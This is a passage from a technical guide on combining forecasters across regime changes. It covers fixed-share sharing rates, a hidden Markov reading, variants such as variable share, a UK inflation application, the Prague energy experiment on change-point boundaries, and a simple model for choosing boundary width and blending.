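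For losses that are not exp-concave, such as absolute error, the guarantee is weaker. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' analysis adds η/8 per step to the bound when losses lie between 0 and 1. Because the main term grows as η shrinks, η must balance the two terms. With the best η, the bound for four switches in 365 steps is about 64, or 0.18 per step, where the worst possible loss is 1. Lu and Zhang note that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth for bounded losses in general. Their own algorithms have tighter bounds on easier data, one when the best sequence has small losses and the other when every forecaster's loss changes slowly.

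### Setting the sharing rate

The best rate, *S*/(*T* − 1), is roughly one divided by the average length of a regime. Four changes a year in daily data give *a* = 0.011. A practitioner can set *S* to the number of regime changes they expect, or to the number of switches beyond which the tracking gain on past data rises little.

The cost of a wrong guess is lopsided. For two forecasters, 365 steps and four switches, the bound changes as follows:

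| Sharing rate used | Bound × η |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the best rate | 28.3 |
| Half the best rate | 23.5 |
| Best rate, 0.011 | 22.7 |
| Twice the best rate | 24.0 |
| Ten times the best rate | 51.4 |

An error of a factor of two in the rate hardly matters. As with the error window, it is safer to guess too low than too high, because a rate that is too low adds loss only at the few switches, while one that is too high adds loss at every step.

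Koolen (2011), in *Combining strategies efficiently*, lists two drawbacks of a fixed switching rate. The penalty for a wrong rate grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the regret keeps growing with that length even if the switches stop. One remedy is a rate that falls over time, such as 1/(*t* + 1) after step *t*. For four evenly spaced switches in 365 steps, this gives a regret bound of 26.9/η, with no switching rate to tune. But the rule reacts more and more slowly as the record grows, so it suits a series expected to settle down and is a poor choice for one that changes regime every spring and autumn.

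Another option is to learn the rate with Bousquet's method, which keeps a separate weight for each combination of forecaster and number of switches so far. A sequence that has switched *k* times in *t* steps shares at the rate (*k* + ½)/*t*, which is close to its own switching frequency. This adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln(*T* − 1) to the bracket in the bound, the same as the penalty for learning the bias of a coin. For 365 steps this adds 3.6, raising the four-switch bound from 22.7/η to 26.4/η. Storage grows with the length of the record, but two forecasters and a year of daily data need about 730 numbers.

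### Fixed share as a hidden Markov model

The random process in the derivation can also be read as a model of the world, known as a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each observation depends on the state at that step. Here the state is which forecaster is best. The share update allows for the chance that the state has just changed, and the loss update applies Bayes' rule, with *e*^(−η × loss) as the likelihood of the outcome under each forecaster. The weights are then the probabilities that each forecaster is now the best.

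This reading suggests a value for the learning rate η. If the outcome equals the best forecaster's prediction plus normal noise with variance σ², the likelihood is proportional to *e*^(−squared error/(2σ²)), so η should be 1/(2σ²). The worst-case guarantee requires 1/(2*M*²), which is nine times smaller if the largest miss, *M*, is 3σ. With the larger rate, the weights react faster but the guarantee no longer holds.

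Under these assumptions, fixed share is the same as the Bayes filter that made fewer errors than the best rolling window in Pambukyan and Nersisyan's comparison. The weighted average of the forecasts also has the lowest expected squared error, which is a reason to average rather than pick the most probable forecaster.

The model assumes that the chance of a change doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted, which is wrong for a heating season. Koolen points out that usually no forecaster is "true", because forecasters predict the data rather than generate them, and that mixing sequences can predict much better than any one sequence. It is safer to treat the prior as a design choice and judge it by the resulting errors.

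### Variants of the sharing step

#### Sharing in proportion to loss

Fixed share moves the same fraction of weight at every step, even when the leading forecaster has just been exactly right. Variable share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced alongside fixed share, makes the fraction depend on each forecaster's loss. For losses between 0 and 1, a forecaster loses the fraction 1 − (1 − α)^loss of its weight, which is zero when its loss is 0 and α when its loss is 1.

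The extra loss then depends on the total loss *L* of the best sequence instead of the number of steps, and grows no faster than *k* log *N* + *k* log(*L*/*k*) for *k* switches. If the best four-switch sequence has a total loss of 40 over 365 steps, the second term falls from 4 ln(365/4), about 18, to 4 ln(40/4), about 9, ignoring constants. The advantage is largest when the best forecaster in each regime is very accurate.

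#### Sharing with the past

When the same few forecasters keep returning, a system can use the weights it gave them in earlier regimes. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) distributes the shared weight according to those past weights instead of equally. A forecaster that dominated last winter had a large weight then, so it receives more of the shared weight than one that has never done well.

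Their simplest version uses the average of all past weights, so it only has to store a running average. A version that favors recent weights has a better bound but has to store the whole history or an approximation of it.

Suppose the best sequence switches 16 times in eight years of daily data, always between the same two of 100 forecasters. Fixed share's bound includes 78/η for identifying the forecaster in each segment, while identifying the pair just once would take 9/η. But Bousquet and Warmuth's bound for mixing past weights includes the term for the switch dates twice rather than once, which adds about 99/η. Mixing past weights therefore has the better guarantee here only if there are more than about 750 forecasters. With only two forecasters, it has no such saving because there is no smaller pool to identify.

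The forecasters also have to be on a fixed list. Assos and colleagues study systems that choose from a continuous range of options, such as the coefficients of a model. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational hardness, they prove that no fast algorithm can take full advantage of earlier choices becoming best again, even when the best sequence alternates between only two options.

#### Choosing when and where to share

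Generalized share lets the sharing rate and the destination of the shared weight vary from step to step. If the rate at a switch is ρ and the forecaster about to become best receives a fraction *q* of the shared weight, the switch adds −ln ρ − ln *q* to the bracket in the bound. Information about when a change is likely, or which forecaster will benefit, can therefore reduce the bound.

Suppose a system with two forecasters expects one change in each of four known 14-day periods. If it shares weight at a rate of 1/14 inside those periods and not at all outside them, the four-switch bound falls from 22.7/η to 15.1/η. But if a change comes outside the periods, the right sequence of forecasters has a prior of zero and the guarantee no longer holds, so the system should keep a small sharing rate all year.

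Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, trained a neural network to make these choices. After each loss arrives, a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) takes every forecaster's recent losses as input and sets the sharing rate and the destinations for the next step. It doesn't make forecasts. Hu ran the dynamic program on completed records to find the best switching sequence, then trained the network to predict when that sequence switches and to which forecaster.

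Hu tested the method on seven types of artificial data, with 32 forecasters, 600 steps and 20 series of each type. The table gives the average regret against the best switching sequence for four of the types and for all seven.

| Data | Exponential weights | Fixed share | Generalized share, hand-set | Generalized share, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switches | 25.7 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
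| Drift | 23.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 23.1 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial | 31.3 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Average of all seven types | 25.8 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.4 |

The learned rule had the lowest average regret on every type, but most of the improvement came from sharing weight at all. Fixed share cut the regret of exponential weights by 22 per cent on average, and the learned rule cut what remained by another 3 per cent. The learned rule's gain over fixed share grew with the number of forecasters, from 2 per cent with 64 to 6 per cent with 1,024. This fits the theory, since equal sharing sends less weight to each forecaster as the list gets longer.

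The results on household electricity use were quite different. On readings taken every ten minutes, the learned rule's regret per step was 57 per cent below that of fixed share and 19 per cent below that of the hand-set version, averaged over benchmarks with 5, 10 and 20 switches. Fixed share was only 4 per cent better than exponential weights. These figures come from a single run on one household.

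The methods rank the same at all three of Hu's benchmarks because changing the benchmark subtracts the same amount from every method's loss. The matching rankings therefore don't show that the result is stable, though Hu takes them as evidence that it is. The benchmarks also leave out the case of no switches, so they don't show whether any method beats the best single forecaster. That comparison matters because Balsubramani found almost no tracking gain on a household electricity series.

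### An application to UK inflation

Chen and colleagues used fixed share to forecast monthly UK inflation up to 24 months ahead, in a preliminary paper dated July 2026. They combined three forecasters:

- a univariate model, which uses only past inflation and its seasonal pattern;
- a macroeconomic model, which uses 36 monthly series such as wages, energy prices and exchange rates;
- a microdata model, which uses the distribution of price changes in about 90,000 individual price quotes a month, summarized in 1,452 statistics.

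The macroeconomic and microdata models both use boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The researchers started with the univariate model and required each of the others to pass their scan test against every model already in the combination, by showing an advantage either over some stretch of months or over the whole sample. Both passed. The learning rate was 0.5, and the sharing rate was 0.02, which corresponds to about four changes in their 215 months. They ran the version for delayed losses described earlier, with separate weights for each horizon.

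The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation.

| Months ahead | Univariate, 2015–2019 | Fixed share, 2015–2019 | Univariate, 2020–2024 | Macroeconomic, 2020–2024 | Microdata, 2020–2024 | Fixed share, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.344 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 | 0.351 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
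| 24 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

Before 2020, the univariate model beat the microdata model at every horizon. Fixed share's error was on average 1.2 per cent higher than the univariate model's, and never more than 9 per cent higher. From 2020 on, when inflation became volatile, fixed share had a lower error than the univariate model at all 24 horizons, by 16 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent at the longest horizons.

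Fixed share also beat all three of its members at 13 of the 24 horizons after 2020. Its average error across horizons was about 2 per cent lower than that of the microdata model, the best of the three over that period. Nobody could have known in 2019 which model would do best, so the fair measure of the rule's value lies between this 2 per cent and the 16 per cent.

For forecasts 12 months ahead, the weight on the microdata model was below one-third before 2020, rose afterwards and peaked in 2023, when inflation was falling but the univariate model kept predicting that it would stay high. The microdata model's average weight rose from 0.21 to 0.41 at six months but only from 0.32 to 0.36 at 12 months, and it fell slightly at the longest horizons. The large gains there came mainly from giving less weight to the univariate model, since the macroeconomic model was also far more accurate than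 that model.

The weights moved slowly because the learning rate was low for losses of this size. At the six-month horizon, the microdata model's error after 2020 was 0.087 lower than the univariate model's. With η = 0.5, that gives η × gap = 0.043 per month, less than half the value in the recovery example. Sharing also pulls the weights back toward one-third. The combination therefore stayed fairly close to an equal-weight average, and some of its gain may come simply from averaging.

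Chen and colleagues measured the value of the microdata by comparing the three-model combination with one that left out the microdata model. From 2020 on, including that model reduced the error at 19 of the 24 horizons, by 2.9 per cent on average and 9.5 per cent at most. Before 2020, including it made no difference on average but raised the error by more than 9 per cent at horizons of 22 to 24 months. A forecaster that is much worse than the others adds error even when its weight is low.

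The researchers also tried a variant that adjusts the learning rate over time, and its average error was within 0.3 per cent of the original's. They report that AdaHedge, the averaging algorithm described earlier, performed poorly on this problem. A single boosted-tree model trained on all the predictors also did worse, by about 20 percentage points before 2020 and 4 afterwards, although it was ahead for forecasts 21 to 24 months out.

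The regret bound is too loose to explain this success. For three forecasters, 215 months and four switches, the formula above gives 23.8/η, or 47.5 percentage points of total absolute error when η = 0.5. That is 0.22 points a month, before adding the terms for absolute loss and delay. The univariate model's own error before 2020 averaged less than 0.19 points at every horizon.

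## Set the width of the boundary around the change point

Regime changes that recur each year, such as the end of the heating season, rarely come on the same day. A system that switches by date can allow for this with a boundary of *b* days on each side of the expected date, within which it chooses between the two forecasters by their recent errors. With *b* = 0, it simply switches on the expected date. If *b* is too small, the system uses the wrong forecaster whenever the change comes very early or late. If *b* is too large, it spends more days than it needs to choosing by recent errors, which can be noisy and favor the wrong forecaster.

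### The Prague experiment

Svoboda and colleagues compared *b* = 0 with *b* = 7 on Prague's hourly gas consumption and on electricity load, both from 2013 to 2020. Each midnight, their system makes forecasts from the previous 72 hours of consumption and weather, the next day's temperature forecast and the calendar. It uses a separate model for each hour, so an error in one hour's forecast doesn't feed into the next.

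Each model is a Hoeffding tree, which is a type of decision tree. A decision tree sorts examples with a series of questions, such as whether the forecast temperature is below 5 °C, and predicts from past examples with the same answers. An ordinary tree is built from the whole dataset, but a Hoeffding tree grows as the data arrive. It adds a question once there are enough examples to be fairly sure that this question separates them better than the next best question. In the Prague system, a tree receives only one example a day, and the system checks whether to add a question to a branch only after seven new examples have reached it. Trees that train on only part of the year therefore grow slowly.

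#### Finding the change points

The researchers located the change points with the PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm. It divides a series into segments to minimize the sum of squared deviations from each segment's mean, plus a fixed penalty for every change point. If the two halves of a stretch of *n* hours have means that differ by *d*, splitting the stretch in the middle reduces the sum of squared deviations by *nd*²/4, so the split is worthwhile only if that reduction exceeds the penalty.

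The paper tested three penalties, which gave 4, 7 and 13 change points. For gas, the largest penalty was six times the smallest, so the smallest penalty allowed change points at shifts about 2.4 times (√6) smaller. Change points had to be at least seven days (168 hours) apart. For electricity, the paper lists the penalties in the opposite order, with the smallest beside the fewest change points. This is probably a mistake in the list, because a smaller penalty can never give fewer change points.

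Because all the dates came from the 2013 data, the researchers scored only the forecasts from 2014 to 2020. Each segment of the year has its own collection of 24 trees. Inside a boundary, the collections from both sides of the change point make forecasts and also train on each day's outcomes.

#### The two rules

The researchers call their error-weighted averaging WAVG and their error-based switching SWITCH. If the two collections' errors on the previous day were *E*₁ and *E*₂, WAVG gives the first collection a weight of 1 − *E*₁/(*E*₁ + *E*₂) and the second the rest, while SWITCH uses only the collection with the smaller error. All 24 hours share the same weights, because the system measures the error of a whole collection. WAVG still gives a quarter of the weight to a collection whose error is three times the other's.

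### What the tables show

The main score is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). It divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, then averages the results over all hours. A forecast of 90 for an outcome of 110 scores 20 per cent. The table also includes two systems that ignore change points, one that uses a single collection all year and one that uses a collection for each quarter.

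| Rule | Gas, 4 change points | Gas, 7 | Gas, 13 | Electricity, 4 change points | Electricity, 7 | Electricity, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by date | 12.32 | 12.60 | 13.09 | 6.83 | 6.83 | 6.99 |
| WAVG | 12.29 | 12.78 | 15.12 | 7.05 | 7.17 | 7.77 |
| SWITCH | 12.48 | 12.81 | 14.72 | 7.10 | 7.11 | 7.74 |
| One collection throughout | 12.94 | 12.94 | 12.94 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| One collection per quarter | 13.14 | 13.14 | 13.14 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

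For gas with four change points, all three rules beat the single collection, and WAVG beat switching by date by only 0.03 points. Every rule got worse with more change points, the two boundary rules much faster than the third. With 13 change points, the single collection beat all three.

For electricity, switching by date beat both boundary rules at every setting, but it beat the single collection by at most 0.01 points. Because dividing the year gained almost nothing, no rule for choosing between the parts could have gained much.

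Switching by date did not always have the lowest error, although Svoboda and colleagues conclude in their summary, and repeat on the page that hosts their code, that it outperformed all other approaches on all metrics and at all settings. WAVG had the lowest error on all three metrics for gas with four change points, as they acknowledge when discussing the results. The single collection did better than switching by date on all three metrics with 13 change points, for both series. For gas with seven change points, it also had lower mean absolute error and mean squared error. Switching by date did better there only on SMAPE, which gives a small miss in summer as much weight as a large one in winter.

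Fewer change points "generally" lower the error, as *Time Series Forecasting*, a Technical University of Ostrava thesis on the method used by Svoboda and colleagues, puts it. In the abstract of their journal article, Svoboda and colleagues leave out "generally" and claim that this holds whichever rule the system uses. For electricity, however, switching by date had slightly lower absolute and squared errors with seven change points than with four.

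#### The cost of a day inside the boundary

The boundary rules differ from switching by date mainly on the days inside a boundary, which are a small part of the year when there are few change points. Dividing the difference in SMAPE by the share of the year inside boundaries gives a rough estimate of the added error on an average boundary day. With 13 change points, 14-day boundaries cover up to 182 days, or half the year. WAVG's gas error was 2.03 points higher than that of switching by date, or about 4.1 points higher on an average boundary day.

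| Change points | Days a year inside boundaries | Gas, WAVG | Gas, SWITCH | Electricity, WAVG | Electricity, SWITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| 7 | 98 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| 13 | 182 | +4.1 | +3.3 | +1.6 | +1.5 |

For electricity, the loss per boundary day hardly depended on the number of change points, so the total loss was roughly proportional to the time spent inside boundaries. For gas, the loss per boundary day was small with four or seven change points and several times as large with 13, so something besides the number of boundary days was making the forecasts worse.

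### Why the boundary did worse with more change points

Several explanations fit the gas results, and the experiment can't separate them because the researchers tried only one boundary width, seven days on each side of the change point.

#### Overlapping boundaries

Change points can be as little as seven days apart, but each boundary lasts 14 days. If two change points fall on days 0 and 7, their boundaries run from day −7 to day 7 and from day 0 to day 14. Three collections then apply to days 0 to 7, but the published formulas combine only two. A segment of 14 days or less between two change points lies entirely inside their boundaries, so its collection never forecasts alone.

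Overlaps are most likely in spring. When the researchers ran PELT separately on the gas data for 2015 and 2018, the segments matched fairly well in summer and autumn but less well in spring, when the level and trend changed often.

The monthly errors for 2020 support the same conclusion. The researchers compared switching by date, with four change points, against WAVG and SWITCH, with 13, using the median percentage error for each month. In April the medians were 14.7 for switching by date, 30.7 for WAVG and 25.8 for SWITCH. In September WAVG and SWITCH did better, with medians of 9.4 and 8.4 against 10.0 for switching by date. WAVG and SWITCH differ only inside boundaries, and their medians were identical in May, July and August, which suggests that no boundary was active in those months. In those months they were at most 0.7 points worse than switching by date, so most of their extra error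 came where boundaries were active. But the comparison changes both the rule and the number of change points, so it can't show how much of the extra error came from each.

#### Segments too short to follow

Thirteen change points divide the year into 14 segments averaging 26 days. In the first year, a tree in an average collection gets 26 examples and has at most three chances to add a first question. With four change points, the average segment has 73 days. Having fewer examples per segment also affects switching by date, whose gas error rose from 12.32 to 13.09. Dividing the year hurt neural networks even more. A medium-sized fully connected network had a gas error of 16.5 with one collection of networks for the whole year and 20.3 with a separate collection for each segment created by four change points.

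Short segments are also hard to date. Suppose a seven-day spell arrives up to 14 days earlier or later than expected, with every offset equally likely. Switching to the spell's own collection on the expected dates is wrong on the spell days it misses and on the expected days when the spell is absent, for an average of 10.5 days in total. Ignoring the spell is wrong on seven days. In general, switching by date is worthwhile only if the spell lasts longer than the largest possible offset.

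Small changes may not be worth modeling even when their dates are known, because a model fitted only to the data after a break avoids bias but has less data to learn from. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, developed a test for whether allowing for a break reduces the squared forecast error. In many macroeconomic series, they found far fewer breaks that matter for forecasting than existing tests indicated. PELT with a small penalty can also detect breaks that don't matter for forecasting, because it chooses segments by how well they fit past data.

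#### Training on the neighbouring regime

Inside a boundary, both collections train on every day's data, so each collection learns from up to seven days beyond each end of its own segment. A simple forecaster shows when this helps. Suppose it predicts the average of its training days, *n* of them from its own segment and *m* from across a change point, where the level differs by λ standard deviations of the daily noise. With noise variance 1, using only its own days adds 1/*n* to the expected squared error. Using all the days adds

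λ²*m*²/(*n* + *m*)² + 1/(*n* + *m*).

The first term is the bias from the other regime, and the second is the smaller variance that comes with more data. The second option is better only when

λ² < 1/*n* + 1/*m*.

A segment of 26 days with 14 outside days meets this condition in the first year if λ is below 0.33. After seven years, with 182 days of its own and 98 from outside, λ has to be below 0.13. The extra data therefore help at first, when the collections have had little training, and do harm later. Svoboda and colleagues observed the same pattern for gas. With 7 or 13 change points, the boundary rules reduced the error only in the first few years. With 13 change points, their error after 2015 was above 15 per cent, compared with below 13 per cent for switching by date.

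The same trade-off applies to more complex models. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a bound on the error of linear models, basis expansions (which fit a sum of simple curves) and neural networks that train on a window containing a break. One term shrinks as the window grows. The other is proportional to the square of the product of the break's size and the share of the window that predates it. Outside days make up 35 per cent of the training data with 13 change points (26-day segments) and 16 per cent with four (73-day segments), so the second term is nearly five times as large with 13 if the breaks are equally large. The bound isn't specific to Hoeffding trees, so this is only a rough guide.

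Outside days can be kept in the training data with less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weights for the days on each side of a known break. In the example above, each outside day should get 1/(1 + *m*λ²) times the weight of an inside day. If λ is 0.5, that is 22 per cent with 14 outside days and 4 per cent with 98. The paper also shows that biases from different regimes can cancel. Gas consumption falls in spring, so it is higher in the segment before and lower in the segment after, and training on a week of each may do less harm than the formula suggests.

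A direct test would keep both collections forecasting inside the boundary but train only the one that the date assigns. If the loss disappeared, training would be the cause. The code for the Prague system is public, with separate notebooks for each rule and lists of the change points, so a practitioner could run this test and vary the width as well. Scoring the days around the change points separately would also help. Svoboda, Kotik and Platos (2024) introduced a metric for this, the Change Point Neighborhood Error, in *Data-driven multi-step energy consumption forecasting with complex seasonality patterns and exogenous variables*, but the tables for the Prague system don't include it.

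### A simple model of the width

The model below is an illustration, not a published method. It shows which quantities determine the best half-width *b*, using three assumptions:

- The true change comes at most *U* days before or after the expected date, and all offsets are equally likely.
- Each day with the wrong forecaster adds δ² to the loss.
- Each day inside the boundary adds *c* to the loss, because the error-based rule sometimes picks the wrong forecaster or gives it some weight.

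The boundary lasts 2*b* days and so costs 2*bc*. If the change comes *x* days from the expected date and *x* is no more than *b*, there is no other cost. If *x* is larger than *b*, the system uses the wrong forecaster for *x* − *b* days. Averaging over all values of *x* from 0 to *U* gives (*U* − *b*)²/(2*U*) wrong days, so

total cost = 2*bc* + δ²(*U* − *b*)²/(2*U*).

The cost is lowest where its derivative, 2*c* − δ²(*U* − *b*)/*U*, is zero, which gives

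*b* = *U*(1 − 2*c*/δ²).

With *U* = 14, δ² = 4 and *c* = 0.5, the best half-width is 10.5 days, with a cost of 12.25. The table shows the total cost for other widths and other values of *c*.

| Cost of the rule per day, *c* | *b* = 0 | *b* = 3.5 | *b* = 7 | *b* = 10.5 | *b* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 19.25 | 14 | 12.25 | 14 |
| 1 | 28 | 22.75 | 21 | 22.75 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 26.25 | 28 | 33.25 | 42 |
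| 2 | 28 | 29.75 | 35 | 43.75 | 56 |

When *c* reaches δ²/2, which is 2 here, it is best to have no boundary, because widening it by a day on each side adds as much loss as it could possibly prevent. The most it could prevent is the loss from using the wrong forecaster for one day.

In the row for *c* = 1.5, a boundary with a seven-day half-width performs the same as no boundary, but a half-width of 3.5 days is better than either. A boundary that fails at seven days may therefore work at three or four. Svoboda and colleagues' Prague results show that their boundary usually did more harm than good at the one width they used, but not whether a narrower one would have beaten switching by date.

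#### Using past dates

The assumption that all offsets are equally likely is not essential. Widening the boundary by a day on each side costs 2*c*, and saves δ² if the change lies beyond the current edge. Whatever the distribution of offsets, the boundary should therefore grow until

probability that the change lies outside the boundary = 2*c*/δ².

A practitioner can estimate this from past dates. If the change came 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 16 days from the expected date, in either direction, in eight past springs, and 2*c*/δ² = 0.25, then two of the eight changes should lie outside the boundary, so any half-width from 9 to 12 days is equally good. Eight dates give only a rough estimate, but the cost changes little near the best width. In the first row of the table, a half-width 3.5 days too small or too large raises the cost by only 14 per cent.

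The expected date should also come from more than one year. The Prague system took all its dates from 2013, when the changes may have been early or late. If every year's change, including the one in 2013, falls independently and uniformly within 14 days of a typical date, a later year's change will be 9.3 days from the 2013 date on average, compared with 7 days from the typical date. Using the 2013 date instead of the typical date raises the best half-width in the example from 10.5 to 14 days, and raises the loss too. Averaging the dates of several past years would avoid most of both increases.

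The width can differ between change points and between the two sides of one. In Prague, the dates were less consistent in spring than in autumn, which is a reason to use a wider boundary in spring, as long as it doesn't reach the next one. If two change points are *D* days apart, their boundaries overlap when *b* exceeds *D*/2, so change points seven days apart allow a half-width of at most 3.5 days. If the best half-width is much larger than *D*/2, it is probably better to drop one of the change points.

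The model treats *c* as fixed, but *c* depends on the rule. A longer error window lowers *c* by making wrong picks rarer. However, a rule that needs several days to notice a change should have a half-width shorter by about that many days. The second forecaster also has to start running before the boundary begins, so that there are enough errors to compare on the first day.

### Blending by date

A boundary can also shift weight gradually from one forecaster to the other without using recent errors. *Advancing Standard Load Profiles with Data-Driven Techniques and Recent Datasets* (2025) does this for standard load profiles, the typical electricity demand curves for a type of customer. Conventional profiles divide the year into three seasons and change abruptly between them. When the researchers assigned periods to seasons from the data, the assignments showed no clear transition point and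 partly alternated between the two seasons for a while. The researchers therefore mixed the two seasonal profiles during the transition, with more weight on the nearer season, and plotted the error for different transition durations. The Prague experiment has no such comparison, but the best duration for a blend may not be the best width for a boundary that uses recent errors.

In the width model, the best blend for squared error weights the new forecaster by the probability that the change has already happened. If the change is equally likely on any day within *U* days of the expected date, this probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the 2*U* days. On a day when the probability is *p*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*)δ². The total over the transition is δ²*U*/3, compared with δ²*U*/2 for switching by date. In the example, these totals are 18.7 and 28.

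An error-based rule with the best width beats the blend only if *c* is below about 0.21δ², or 0.85 in the example. A boundary is therefore worth comparing with a blend as well as with switching by date, especially if errors arrive late or are very noisy. Blending helps because squared error penalizes large misses heavily. For absolute error, under the same assumptions, a blend can't beat switching by date.

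When the date of the change is certain, a blend can still be used to avoid a jump in the forecast. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) combines two weather models, one of which stops 120 hours ahead while the other continues to 360 hours. The handover point is known exactly, so *U* is zero and the width model gives no reason for a boundary. The researchers tested two placements for a three-hour blend. One reduced the shorter model's weight over the last three hours before it stopped, with limits of 75, 50 and 25 per cent of its earlier value. The other carried the difference between the two forecasts into the next three hours, with the same declining weights.

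### When the date itself is uncertain

The width model needs a range of possible dates, and a single past change may be the only evidence. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) proposes a rule for reporting a window of dates that probably contains a break. Each window has a posterior probability, which is the probability, given the data, that at least one break happened within it. A wider window always has a probability at least as high, so the rule also charges for width. Let *c*₀ be the cost of missing a true break, *c*₁ the cost of reporting a window without one, and κ the cost of each period beyond the first. Reporting a window of *L* periods has the lower expected cost when

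probability of a break in the window > (*c*₁ + κ(*L* − 1))/(*c*₀ + *c*₁).

If *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1 and κ is 0.02, a single day needs a probability above 0.50, and a 14-day window needs one above 0.63. This rule treats a break one day outside the window as no better than one ten days outside it. The width model penalizes each day with the wrong forecaster, so distant dates matter more.

Pesaran and colleagues instead use a range of break dates to weight past observations in training. With a known break date and plenty of data, it would be best to train only on the observations after the break. If the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, their approximate solution is to average the weights that would be best for each possible date. Observations before the range get no weight, those after it get equal weights, and the weights rise steadily in between. The formula doesn't need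 the size of the break, and uncertainty about the size matters much less than uncertainty about the date.

They simulated series whose level shifts once, and compared a narrow range for the break date, from 75 to 98 per cent of the way through the data, with a range covering the whole sample. The table shows the mean squared forecast error, relative to weighting all observations equally, for series of 100 observations with a break ten observations before the end.

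| Size of the shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Date known | Narrow range | Whole sample as the range | Date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

When the shift was small or moderate, the narrow range gave nearly all the benefit of knowing the break date. Estimating a single date was better only for the largest shift, which is easy to locate. The narrow range always contained the true break, so the experiment didn't test what happens when it misses.

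In a second experiment, the level drifted very slowly over 50 observations, with no distinct break. The narrow range gave an error 12 per cent higher than equal weights, while the whole-sample range gave an error only 2 per cent higher. Some uncertainty about the date can therefore justify a wider range even when a narrow one looks plausible.

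## Match the rule to an abrupt or a gradual shift

The best rule depends on how abruptly the series moves from one regime to the other. After an abrupt shift, only the new forecaster is right, so any weight left on the old one adds error. During a gradual shift, the truth lies between the two forecasts for a while, so an average can match it when neither forecaster alone can.

### A shift along a straight line

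Suppose the old forecaster always predicts 0 and the new one always predicts δ. The true level moves without noise in a straight line from 0 to δ over *D* steps. After a fraction *p* of the move, the old forecaster misses by *p*δ and the new one by (1 − *p*)δ, so the ideal weight on the new forecaster is *p*.

A perfectly timed switch uses the old forecaster for the first half of the move and the new one for the second half. Its error is zero at both ends and δ/2 in the middle. An equal average always predicts δ/2, so its error is δ/2 at both ends and zero in the middle. Both methods have a mean squared error of δ²/12 over the shift, for a total of *D*δ²/12, or 6.67 when *D* = 20 and δ = 2.

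Weights inversely proportional to absolute error do much better. The new forecaster's weight is *p*δ/(*p*δ + (1 − *p*)δ) = *p*, which is ideal. In practice, the errors come from the previous step, so the weight is one step behind and the forecast misses by δ/*D* at each step. The total squared error is δ²/*D*, or 0.2 in the example.

Weights inversely proportional to squared error move too sharply. A quarter of the way through the shift, the new forecaster gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.25, and three-quarters of the way through it gets 0.9 instead of 0.75. The total squared error with these weights is 1.1, including the error from the one-step lag.

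The table compares this gradual shift with an abrupt one of the same size. The averaging rows weight forecasters by inverse absolute error, and each total covers the steps until the rule has fully adjusted. Equal weights never adjust, so their totals cover 20 steps.

| Rule | Gradual shift (20 steps) | Abrupt shift (1 step) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly timed switch | 6.7 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 6.7 | 20 |
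| Averaging, last error only | 0.2 | 4 |
| Averaging, 7-step window | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Averaging, 14-step window | 9.1 | 20.7 |
| Switching, last error only | 6.9 | 4 |
| Switching, 7-step window | 9.9 | 16 |
| Switching, 14-step window | 18 | 30 |

Reacting late does less harm when the shift is gradual. Switching *d* steps late adds *d*δ² after an abrupt shift, but only *d*²δ²/*D* during a gradual one, because the two forecasters are almost equally good around the halfway point. With a seven-step window, the switch comes four steps late, adding 16 in the abrupt case and 3.2 in the gradual one.

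### What noise does to the weights

Averaging on the last error alone has a low error only when there is no noise. If the last outcome fell between two constant forecasts, inverse-absolute-error weights make the next forecast equal to that outcome, including its noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, numerical integration gives an added squared error of about 8 over the 20 steps. The added squared error of equal weights stays at 6.67 because they ignore past outcomes.

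Averaging the errors over a long window makes the weights steadier, but noise still pulls them toward one half, as it does after an abrupt shift. When the old forecaster is exactly right, its mean absolute error is 0.80 and the new one's is 2.02, so the new forecaster gets a weight of 0.28 instead of 0. This pull adds only about 1.8 to the total squared error during the shift, because the ideal weight is often near one half then, but it adds 0.32 at every step in a settled regime.

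Weights that take account of how the two forecasters' errors move together avoid this pull. Let *S*ₒₒ and *S*ₙₙ be the sums of the old and new forecasters' squared errors over the window, and *S*ₒₙ the sum of the products of their errors. The weight on the new forecaster that minimizes squared error over the window is

(*S*ₒₒ − *S*ₒₙ) / (*S*ₒₒ + *S*ₙₙ − 2*S*ₒₙ).

When both forecasts are constant, the combined forecast is then the average of the last *m* outcomes. During a gradual shift, that average lags the truth by (*m* + 1)/2 steps, and its noise has variance σ²/*m*. Ignoring the two ends of the shift, the added squared error per step is

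σ²/*m* + ((*m* + 1)δ/(2*D*))².

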